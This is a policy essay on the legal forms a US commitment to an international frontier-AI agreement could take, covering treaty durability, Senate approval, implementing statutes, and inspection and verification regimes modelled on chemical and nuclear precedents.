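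In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly every other state to join once the two had agreed, with sanctions available for those that refused. This is plausible given the two countries' influence, but no similar agreement has tested it.

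Members of an AI agreement would have one advantage over members of a climate agreement, because AI's essential hardware comes from a few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Members could therefore deny advanced chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members threatened to restrict trade. But American companies design most of those chips. Without the United States, members would depend on the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and on Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and both rely on American military protection.

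The slow response in the Paris simulation probably does not carry over to AI agreements. Countries adjust climate targets over years, while an AI developer outside an agreement could pull ahead in months. A lead in AI might also make a country more powerful than its neighbours, which emissions usually don't. Governments would therefore have a stronger reason to abandon AI limits than they have had to leave the Paris Agreement.

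The court's experience is more relevant to US pressure on members of an AI agreement. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. A future administration could similarly demand that members exempt American developers from the agreement. Kelley's study suggests that some members would refuse, especially those with a strong rule of law. However, they would have more to lose than in 2003 if the United States could restrict their access to leading models and chips.

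One objection to this approach is that China's choices depend on competition rather than on whether the United States is a party to an agreement. On this view, China will limit its developers if it believes American companies are also slowing down, or if it fears the technology itself.

China's record mostly supports the objection. It stayed in the Paris Agreement through both American withdrawals and made its carbon neutrality pledge during the first. It endorsed the 2025 Paris summit statement on AI when the United States refused, though it gave up almost nothing by doing so. It has stayed out of the International Criminal Court for its own reasons.

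But whether the United States is legally bound can change how American and Chinese companies compete. The worked example fixed China's cost of joining at 40. In reality, that cost would be much higher if American companies remained unrestricted, and lower if a treaty limited them and inspectors could confirm it. If the United States ratified an agreement as loose as the Council of Europe's, Chinese policy on frontier models would therefore probably not change, because the agreement would barely slow American developers. China's climate pledges are a poor guide, since its companies profit from selling solar panels and batteries to countries that cut emissions. They would have no comparable market if China limited the training of its own AI models.

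## How long American commitments last

Other governments gain more from American membership of an agreement if membership makes the United States more likely to keep its promises. Most parties to most treaties comply, but this doesn't prove that joining changes their behaviour, because governments tend to join agreements that require what they already intended to do.

### Whether joining changes behaviour

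Suppose that 60 of 100 countries would keep their currency markets open with or without a treaty, and that 50 of those 60 join a treaty requiring open markets. All 50 members comply, as do 10 of the 50 countries that did not join. Because of selection bias, the treaty appears to have raised compliance from 20 to 100 percent, although it has not changed any country's policy.

Political scientists have argued over a real case of this kind, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which forbids members to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Members can put off accepting the article for years, so researchers can compare those that have accepted it with those that have not. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it restricted payments less often, and concluded that the legal commitment was part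 of the reason.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) objected that such a comparison must also allow for causes that nobody can observe directly. A government's determination to keep its markets open, for example, affects both whether it accepts Article VIII and how it behaves afterwards, but no dataset records it. She built a statistical model that allowed for such shared causes and found that the commitment had little effect of its own.

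Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a treaty can screen out unwilling countries and still constrain those that join. They also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved causes are distributed. They instead matched each country that had accepted Article VIII with a similar one that had not, and still found an effect. But matching accounts only for measured characteristics, so it cannot fully answer von Stein's objection.

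Selection is probably strong for Article II treaties, because 67 senators are unlikely to accept a text that demands much that powerful American groups oppose. The Senate has also attached reservations to human rights treaties so that the United States could comply with little or no change to its laws.

### What treaties achieve on average

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the statistical research on treaties of all kinds. Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies. They combined the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

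Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have smaller effects.

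The finding that treaties with penalties do better may also partly reflect which governments join them, because governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking a treaty when they expect to keep it.

The review's overall result doesn't prove that every treaty outside trade and finance failed, because some had too few good studies and some are almost impossible to test. The Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to have the most harmful effects, but every UN member except the United States has joined it, so researchers have almost no countries outside the treaty to compare with its parties.

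Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. Alternatively, governments may change their policies before they ratify, which leaves less change to measure afterwards. Under either explanation, an American signature without ratification could have some effect, but the review did not test that for the United States.

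### How long American agreements survive

Small differences in the yearly risk of losing a commitment become large over time. If, hypothetically, 90 percent of commitments survived each year, 35 percent would remain after ten years, compared with 74 percent if 97 percent survived each year.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. One in five had ended by 2012, after an average of 7.3 years. The study counts an agreement as ended when it drops off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. Article II treaties, identified by their Senate document numbers, made up 5 percent of the sample, and the rest were executive agreements.

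Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The method can include agreements still in force when the study ended, even though nobody knows how long they will last. He adjusted for the president who signed each agreement, its subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. Article II treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis. A typical agreement concluded in 1982 had an estimated 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was an Article II treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement.

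The table converts those estimates into yearly rates, on the simplifying assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| | Survive each year | Left after 4 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, high risk | 90% | 66% | 35% | 4% |
| Hypothetical, lower risk | 97% | 89% | 74% | 40% |
| Executive agreements, from Nyarko's estimate | 97.7% | 91% | 79% | 50% |
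| Article II treaties, from Nyarko's estimate | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 85% |

The State Department's list does not separate executive agreements that Congress authorised from those the president made alone, which might end sooner. Nyarko tested whether these short-lived agreements could explain why Article II treaties last longer than executive agreements. When he removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, treating that tenth as agreements the president made alone, the treaties still lasted longer.

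The political scientist Barbara Koremenos made the more serious criticism, in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), that Nyarko did not account for how long governments meant their agreements to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States made four agreements to sell farm surpluses to Taiwan. Each was temporary, so the two governments could adjust the quantities and products in the next one. Nyarko's method would have counted the end of each as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos also found that, of the 76 agreements involving the United States in a random sample of international agreements, the executive agreements were far more likely than the rest to have a planned end.

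She adds that an agreement can last because it demands little. In her view, the temporary international coffee agreements, which set export quotas, were a deeper commitment for the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

Swaine (2019) points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement that the United States violates can stay on the list for years. Nyarko therefore measured how long agreements stayed in force, which is only loosely related to whether the United States complied with them.

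Nyarko concludes that foreign governments will trust American promises more when they are made as Article II treaties. But his data do not include what foreign governments thought, and Swaine found few cases in which a partner had insisted on Senate approval. The demand that the SALT II arms agreement be a treaty, for example, came from American senators.

The study is also a weak guide to AI agreements. Its 15 and 50 percent estimates use a defence agreement with Mexico as the typical agreement, and only 1 percent of the defence agreements in the sample were Article II treaties. That share was highest in extradition, at 94 percent. A later president is more likely to want to escape limits on a major American industry than to escape an extradition treaty.

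*Treaties in Force* also leaves out political commitments, the form the United States has used most for AI. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022) that such commitments increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements. Nyarko's results don't measure how long political commitments last.

### The law of leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Most treaties have a withdrawal clause. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos found such clauses in about 70 percent of the agreements she sampled. If a treaty has none, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

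The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Congress ended the country's treaties with France by statute in 1798, but since the early twentieth century presidents have usually ended treaties on their own.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court did not decide whether a president can end a treaty without the Senate's consent. President Carter had given a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued because the Senate had not agreed. The Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a court to step in because Congress as a body had not opposed the president.

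Powell's reasoning leaves open what would happen if Congress passed a law against withdrawal, as it has since done for NATO. The defence authorisation act of December 2023 forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and forbids spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal.

No president has tested the NATO provision, but the first Trump administration ignored a weaker one. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, but Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department then advised that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power to carry out treaties. A president could use the same argument about NATO, and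 it is unclear who would have the right to challenge him in court.

The law on leaving congressional-executive agreements is even less settled. Hathaway argues that a president acting alone would find it harder to leave one than to leave an Article II treaty. In both cases, a president who leaves can still be bound at home by any implementing legislation, which remains in force until Congress repeals it or it expires.

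### Three American exits

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The treaty ended in June 2002, nearly thirty years after it entered into force. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that both countries had ratified but that had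 never entered into force.

The nuclear deal with Iran lasted much less time. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Political commitments vary widely in how formal and specific they are (Congressional Research Service, 2015). This one had about 150 pages of detailed terms but did not legally bind the United States. Months before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

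President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, less than three years after governments had agreed to it. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Trump gave no notice period, although companies had up to 180 days to wind down their business with Iran before sanctions returned. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages.

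The ABM Treaty may have outlasted the Iran deal for reasons other than Senate approval. The treaty had almost unanimous support at the start, and both superpowers wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defences. The Iran deal faced strong opposition in Congress from the beginning. A president probably could not have won the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify it as a treaty, so without a political commitment there may have been no agreement.

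The Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, in October 1992. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the convention. Thirty-one of the 66 belonged to the UN system. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States cannot leave before January 2027.

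The decision to leave the UN climate convention could make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement. Biden rejoined Paris in 2021 by sending the UN a document that took effect thirty days later. But only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first.

Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original approval normally remains valid after withdrawal. The Senate approved the treaty's text without setting a time limit, and a president can wait years after a Senate vote before ratifying.

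The opposing argument is that the Senate consented to one ratification, and that its consent does not cover a second. On this view, senators who approved the convention in 1992 could not have judged whether rejoining it would make sense decades later. No court has decided the question. Galbraith's argument seems stronger for a treaty whose text has barely changed, but a president who relied on it should expect a lawsuit, and other governments could not be sure that American membership was valid.

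### What Senate approval adds

Bush and Trump each ended American participation in an agreement without a vote in Congress. The notice periods in the ABM Treaty and the climate convention slowed withdrawal, and negotiators can write them into executive agreements too.

Senate approval can make it harder for a president to reinterpret an agreement while remaining in it, because senators can hold the president to what the executive branch told them when they approved it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed the testing of some space-based defences previously understood to be banned. Senators led by Sam Nunn objected that the executive branch had told the Senate otherwise in 1972, and Congress refused to fund tests that the original interpretation prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to that interpretation in 1993.

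Other governments can also infer from a large Senate majority that an agreement had support in both parties at the time of the vote. This is useful evidence about the next few years, but it weakens as senators leave and the country's interests change. The United States left the ABM Treaty almost thirty years after the Senate vote.

American policy on frontier AI has changed much faster. Biden's executive order on reporting safety tests came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, where American officials presented it as evidence that the United States was acting on the risks. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it came out. Three days after revoking it, he told agencies to review everything they had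 done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

Ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention would not have preserved the reporting requirement, because the convention does not require developers to report safety tests to their governments. Once the convention is in force, a party can also withdraw on little more than three months' notice. A statute would have protected the requirement better.

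## What legal form is needed to bind AI companies and admit inspectors

Legal form matters more for an AI agreement than for one about a government's own weapons. A president can carry out a promise to dismantle a missile submarine by ordering the navy to do it. A promise to limit the training of frontier models would mainly restrict private companies, and a president can give them orders only if a law provides the power.

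### From an international promise to a duty on a company

Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning American courts can apply them directly, as they would a statute. Under one provision, courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements, and Mulligan notes that a federal appeals court treated it as self-executing in 2021. Non-self-executing provisions bind the United States internationally, but courts generally cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. The Supreme Court treats a provision as non-self-executing if its text shows that the drafters did not mean courts to enforce it, or if the Senate approved the treaty on the condition that the provision be non-self-executing.

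*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what can happen without such legislation. Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death for murder, without telling him that he could contact his consulate, a right he had under a 1963 treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's memorandum bound Texas. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges. Congress passed no law to enforce the ruling, and the United States broke its obligation when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

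A frontier AI treaty would almost certainly need a statute, however its drafters worded it. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot spend federal money by itself, and some have suggested that it cannot create crimes either. Inspections cost money, and a limit on training would be weak without penalties.

The promise would reach a developer in four steps:

1. The United States consents to be bound.
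2. Congress passes a law that limits what companies may do, sets penalties and says who may inspect.
3. An agency writes regulations that define which models and sites the law covers.
4. Companies file declarations and admit inspectors, and courts act against those that refuse.

A congressional-executive agreement can combine the first two steps in one statute. With an Article II treaty, the House first votes at the second step, after the Senate has approved the text. Mulligan notes that lawyers have argued since the early years of the Constitution about whether Congress must then pass the implementing law, and no court has settled the question.

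### What a president could order now

Without new legislation, a president could apply an AI agreement to the government's own laboratories and data centres and write its rules into federal contracts, but developers could turn down those contracts.

Export controls reach further: under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require licences for sending advanced chips or technical data abroad. In January 2025 it extended licensing to the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the largest closed models, though in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. But a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers exports nothing, so a president cannot use these powers to limit the training.

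The Defense Production Act of 1950, on which Biden based his reporting requirement for safety tests, lets the president demand reports and inspect premises where necessary to administer the act. As long as Congress keeps renewing it, a president could probably use it to learn a good deal about American data centres. But it was written to secure supplies for national defence and does not provide for foreign inspectors.

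A president who ordered companies to stop training above some threshold without authorisation from Congress would probably lose in court. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Court has also grown more reluctant to find large powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could push the electricity industry away from coal. A cap on training across the AI industry would be a comparably large step.

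A president acting alone could therefore offer other governments some information, export controls, and visits to companies that agree to be visited. Congress would have to authorize a general limit on training, or entry by foreign inspectors over a company's objection.

### Constitutional limits on the statute

A treaty can sometimes let Congress pass laws it otherwise could not. Lower courts struck down a law protecting migratory birds that Congress had passed without a treaty, but in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a later one because it carried out a valid treaty with Britain.

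The justices came close to revisiting that decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the belongings and front door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault. The other three thought the act did cover the assault and was unconstitutional to that extent.

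*Bond* poses little threat to an AI statute. Frontier developers buy chips and sell services across state lines, so Congress could regulate them under its power over interstate commerce, without relying on *Missouri v. Holland*. Prosecutors might have trouble using a vaguely worded law against, say, a student experimenting on a home computer.

Individual rights are a more serious limit, because a treaty cannot override them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court applied it to routine safety inspections of businesses. If the owner refuses entry, the inspector needs a warrant, but can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan. The Court has made exceptions for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI development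 has no such history.

The government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep trade secrets confidential and then discloses them, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Permanent cameras or monitoring equipment in a private data centre could lead to a similar claim, because the Court has treated permanent physical occupation of property as a taking. The Constitution allows such takings for public use if the government pays.

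Rules on research would be the most exposed to legal challenge. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition prohibit some work on AI algorithms as well as large training runs. A law that stopped American scientists from publishing or discussing such work would face a strong free speech challenge.

The Constitution also makes it harder to update an agreement after the US has joined. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that it could not enforce a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as law against a US agency, partly because doing so would have raised constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. If the parties to an AI agreement voted to lower a computing threshold, American companies might not have to comply until a US agency or Congress adopted the change.

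### How chemical inspectors enter American plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for international inspections of private American companies. It covers commercial plants as well as military sites, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the treaty's verification system as the most extensive and intrusive in arms control.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the United States became the 75th country to ratify it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so senators attached 28 conditions that bound the president. The U.S. Senate (1997) required him to certify before ratification that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and that officials would get a warrant whenever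 an owner refused entry.

The Senate declared that it would consider agreements that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as Article II treaties. Senators could cite this to oppose using an executive agreement for military AI, though an older statute also allows Congress to authorise such limits by ordinary legislation.

Congress passed the implementing act eighteen months later, in October 1998, as part of a large spending bill. Agencies then argued over their roles until President Clinton assigned them in June 1999. Meanwhile, the United States had not declared the industrial plants that the convention covers, which put it in breach of a treaty it had helped to design. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a critical review from 1999, did not expect the declaration before about April 2000. She reports that Italy, China, France and Germany were among the governments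 that threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until the United States submitted it.

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets out the procedure. When the international inspectorate announces a routine inspection, the US government notifies the plant, within six hours if possible, and asks for consent. If the owner refuses, which they may do "for any reason or no reason", the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if an official swears, among other things, that the plant has to report under the act and that the inspectorate chose it by the convention's procedures. For plants handling the less dangerous chemicals, the official must also show that the visit would not take the national total above 20 for the year.

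A challenge inspection is different because it follows an accusation by another government and can target any site. If the owner refuses, the act requires a criminal search warrant, which a judge can issue only on probable cause. The accusing government's suspicions may not meet that standard. The convention's drafters partly foresaw this problem and let a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, but the country must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in some other way.

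Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies each team, except at weapons destruction plants. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not take part, so companies need not fear that an arms inspection will also serve as a pollution check. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it.

Companies also have remedies if their secrets leak. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* bars the government from claiming sovereign immunity when a company sues over an inspector's actions. If an employee of the inspectorate deliberately discloses an American company's confidential information and causes it a loss, the Senate's conditions require the president to seek a waiver of that person's immunity. If the immunity is not waived, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution until the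 matter is resolved.

### The exceptions and the copies

Smithson objected to three parts of the implementing act. It lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. It bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. It also exempted chemical mixtures with a concentration below 80 percent from some declarations, so fewer plants had to declare what they made than under the 30 percent threshold that American officials and industry had informally agreed on with other governments.

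Two governments told the head of the inspectorate that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. India's implementing act of 2000 contains a very similarly worded ban. Smithson also found that Russia and South Korea had repeated, almost word for word, American officials' reasons for restricting the tagging and sampling of munitions, and that India had resisted letting inspectors use weighing equipment after the United States had.

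Much of her evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and she accepts that all governments are inclined to limit inspections. Some would have found their own excuses to do so. But the close match in wording suggests that the American example at least made the restrictions easier to defend. It would also have been hard for the United States to object credibly to restrictions that resembled its own.

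The exceptions did not stop inspectors from verifying the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with the American one in 2023. They matter more for finding undeclared weapons. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had the chance to refuse one.

According to Smithson, the chemical industry did not ask for the three exemptions. It had helped design the inspections and called the burden reasonable. Support from AI companies might therefore not be enough to keep similar exemptions out of an AI statute.

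### Nuclear inspectors at civilian sites

The United States volunteered to open nuclear plants to foreign inspectors, although the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires this only of countries without nuclear weapons. It did so partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the United States gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of eligible civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The United States leaves out facilities of direct significance to national security.

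American civilian reactors already operated under federal licences, so regulators could require operators to admit International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors as part of licensing. A later agreement extended the agency's access to sites beyond the licensed plants. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed an implementing act with its own warrant procedure in 2006, and the agreement took effect only in 2009.

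Training a frontier model does not require a federal licence. If Congress created one, it could make inspection a condition of the licence. This would suit inspectors stationed continuously in data centres better than a separate warrant for each visit.

### What inspectors would check in frontier AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks inspectors would have to perform: locating advanced chips, confirming that known data centres are not running prohibited training, and ensuring that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses.

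Locating chips could begin with supply records and company declarations. Inspectors would then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could do this with existing technology, but only with access to the sites. Chips that report their own location might later make some visits unnecessary.

Checking training is harder. A data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust. Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that they could still be used to answer users' questions but would be inefficient for a large training run. Finished models could be tested on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other.

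Staff interviews and whistleblower protections would support all of these checks. Both need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective.

The table shows what each legal form could deliver. One column covers both Article II treaties and executive agreements that have no new statute to support them, because the president would have to rely on the same existing powers for most of these steps.

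| Step | Needs access to private sites? | Political commitment | Treaty or executive agreement, no new statute | Any binding form plus a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report where advanced chips are | No | From willing companies; existing laws can compel some reports | Much the same | Yes |
| Count chips in declared data centres | Yes | If the owner agrees | Foreign inspectors need the owner's consent | Yes, with a warrant or licence condition |
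| Check large training runs | Yes, or monitoring equipment on site | If the developer agrees | US officials might compel some records; foreign inspectors need consent | Yes, with protection for trade secrets |
| Test a developer's model | Needs access to the model, sometimes to the site | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Inspect an undeclared site | Yes | If the owner agrees | If the owner agrees | Yes, but a judge may demand probable cause |
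| Interview staff | No | Volunteers only | Volunteers only | Yes, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Stop a prohibited training run | No | If the developer agrees | Probably not by order | Yes |

The new statute therefore matters more here than whether the Senate or both houses approve the agreement. It could also remove an obstacle in existing export rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A Chinese inspector might otherwise need an American licence to look at some of the equipment.

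The inspections would be much more extensive than those at chemical plants. The less dangerous kinds of chemical plant can each have at most two routine inspections a year. Scher and colleagues would start with continuous physical access for inspectors, and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. That requirement would apply to universities and many ordinary companies. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

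### Whether Chinese compliance can be verified

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects the whole idea. He said on Fox News in September 2026 that China had already refused to slow down and that its promises on AI, unlike the Soviet Union's on nuclear weapons, could not be checked. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

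Scher and Thiergart considered much the same problem nearly two years earlier. They imagined the United States and China checking each other, with each government able to spend heavily on cheating, and concluded that verification was probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice. They argue that inspectors inside the data centres can often make up for technology that is not ready.

They caution that most of the methods need years of research, that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and that the science of testing models is immature. Scher and colleagues think their later proposal would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. Both reports come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI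 development and so has reason to hope that verification is possible.

Sacks is largely right about what the United States could confirm from outside China. His claim that verification is impossible is weaker, because the researchers' answer relies on inspectors. Neither government has agreed to admit them, and whether China would is a political question that only negotiation could settle.

The Senate has accepted imperfect verification before, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention while recording its concern about the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance. Senators might want stronger verification for an AI agreement, because a hidden lead in AI might change the balance of power, which a hidden chemical stockpile was unlikely to do.

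The doubts are mutual. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own AI companies. Voluntary promises by those companies would do little to meet that demand. A statute that opened American data centres to inspectors would do more, unless it let the president turn inspectors away, because China could then claim the same right.

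## Forms a US commitment on frontier AI could take

The United States has eight main options for a commitment on frontier AI, from staying out of every agreement to joining an existing convention with reservations. The table ranks them roughly from least to most formal. The times in the table are counted from when governments have agreed what to do, because nobody can predict how long the talks would take.

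| Form | Who can act | How fast | What it could cover | What a partner could rely on | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Nobody has to | At once | Nothing | American interests and customary law | A later administration joins something |
| Unilateral policy | The president or an agency; Congress for a statute | Days for an order, months or years for a rule or statute | Government AI, federal contracts and export controls; companies if a statute allows | Whatever it can observe | The president reverses an order at will; Congress must repeal a statute |
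| Matched unilateral steps | Each leader, within existing law | Days or weeks | The same subjects, in both countries | The American wish to keep the other side's matching step | Either side stops, without notice |
| Political commitment with an incident channel | The president, who may have to report it to Congress | On announcement, plus time to set up the channel | Talks, notification, shared testing, voluntary action by companies | A public promise and somebody to call | Either side stops, usually without notice |
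| Sole executive agreement | The president | On signature, if the text says so | Matters within the president's own powers, such as notification | A legal duty, backed by one president | As the text provides; the president can withdraw |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house | Months or years; on signature if Congress has authorised it in advance | Nearly anything Congress can regulate, including companies and inspections | A legal duty and usually a statute | As the text provides; lawyers dispute whether the president can withdraw alone |
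| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of senators present; both houses for any implementing legislation | Months or years | The same, once implementing legislation passes | A legal duty and broad support in the Senate at the time | As the text provides; presidents have withdrawn alone |
| Accession with reservations | As for the three binding forms above | No new text to negotiate, but approval may take years | The existing text, minus the excluded terms | A legal duty to keep the remaining terms | As the convention provides |

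How much a commitment restrains companies depends mainly on whether Congress passes a statute, so a more formal commitment does not always restrain them more. Senate approval of a treaty can take months or years. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty in December 2010, less than nine months after it was signed, but took more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Accession is mostly theoretical for now. The United States has already signed the only treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's convention, so it would join by ratifying rather than acceding. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adapt its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its regions. Accession would become a real option if other governments concluded an agreement on frontier AI first.

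Politics rules out more of these options than law does. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in a November 2026 speech, though he added that AI has "some bad elements" that governments must manage carefully. While he is president, the realistic options are probably those that need no vote in Congress and involve only a few governments.

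### The matching nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush announced these steps without negotiating them with the Soviet Union, but invited it to match them. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

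The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They signed it in July 1991, but it did not enter into force until December 1994. In July 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States had already finished withdrawing its ground- and sea-based tactical nuclear weapons from deployment around the world.

Both leaders had reasons to want these cuts anyway. Nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose when the country reunited. The attempted coup in Moscow that August had also raised fears about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke up.

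Neither side in the arrangement had promised to declare its stocks or admit inspectors. The weakness of the arrangement appeared in 2004, when the State Department complained that Russia had not fully carried out its part and the Russian foreign ministry replied that the steps had been goodwill gestures rather than obligations.

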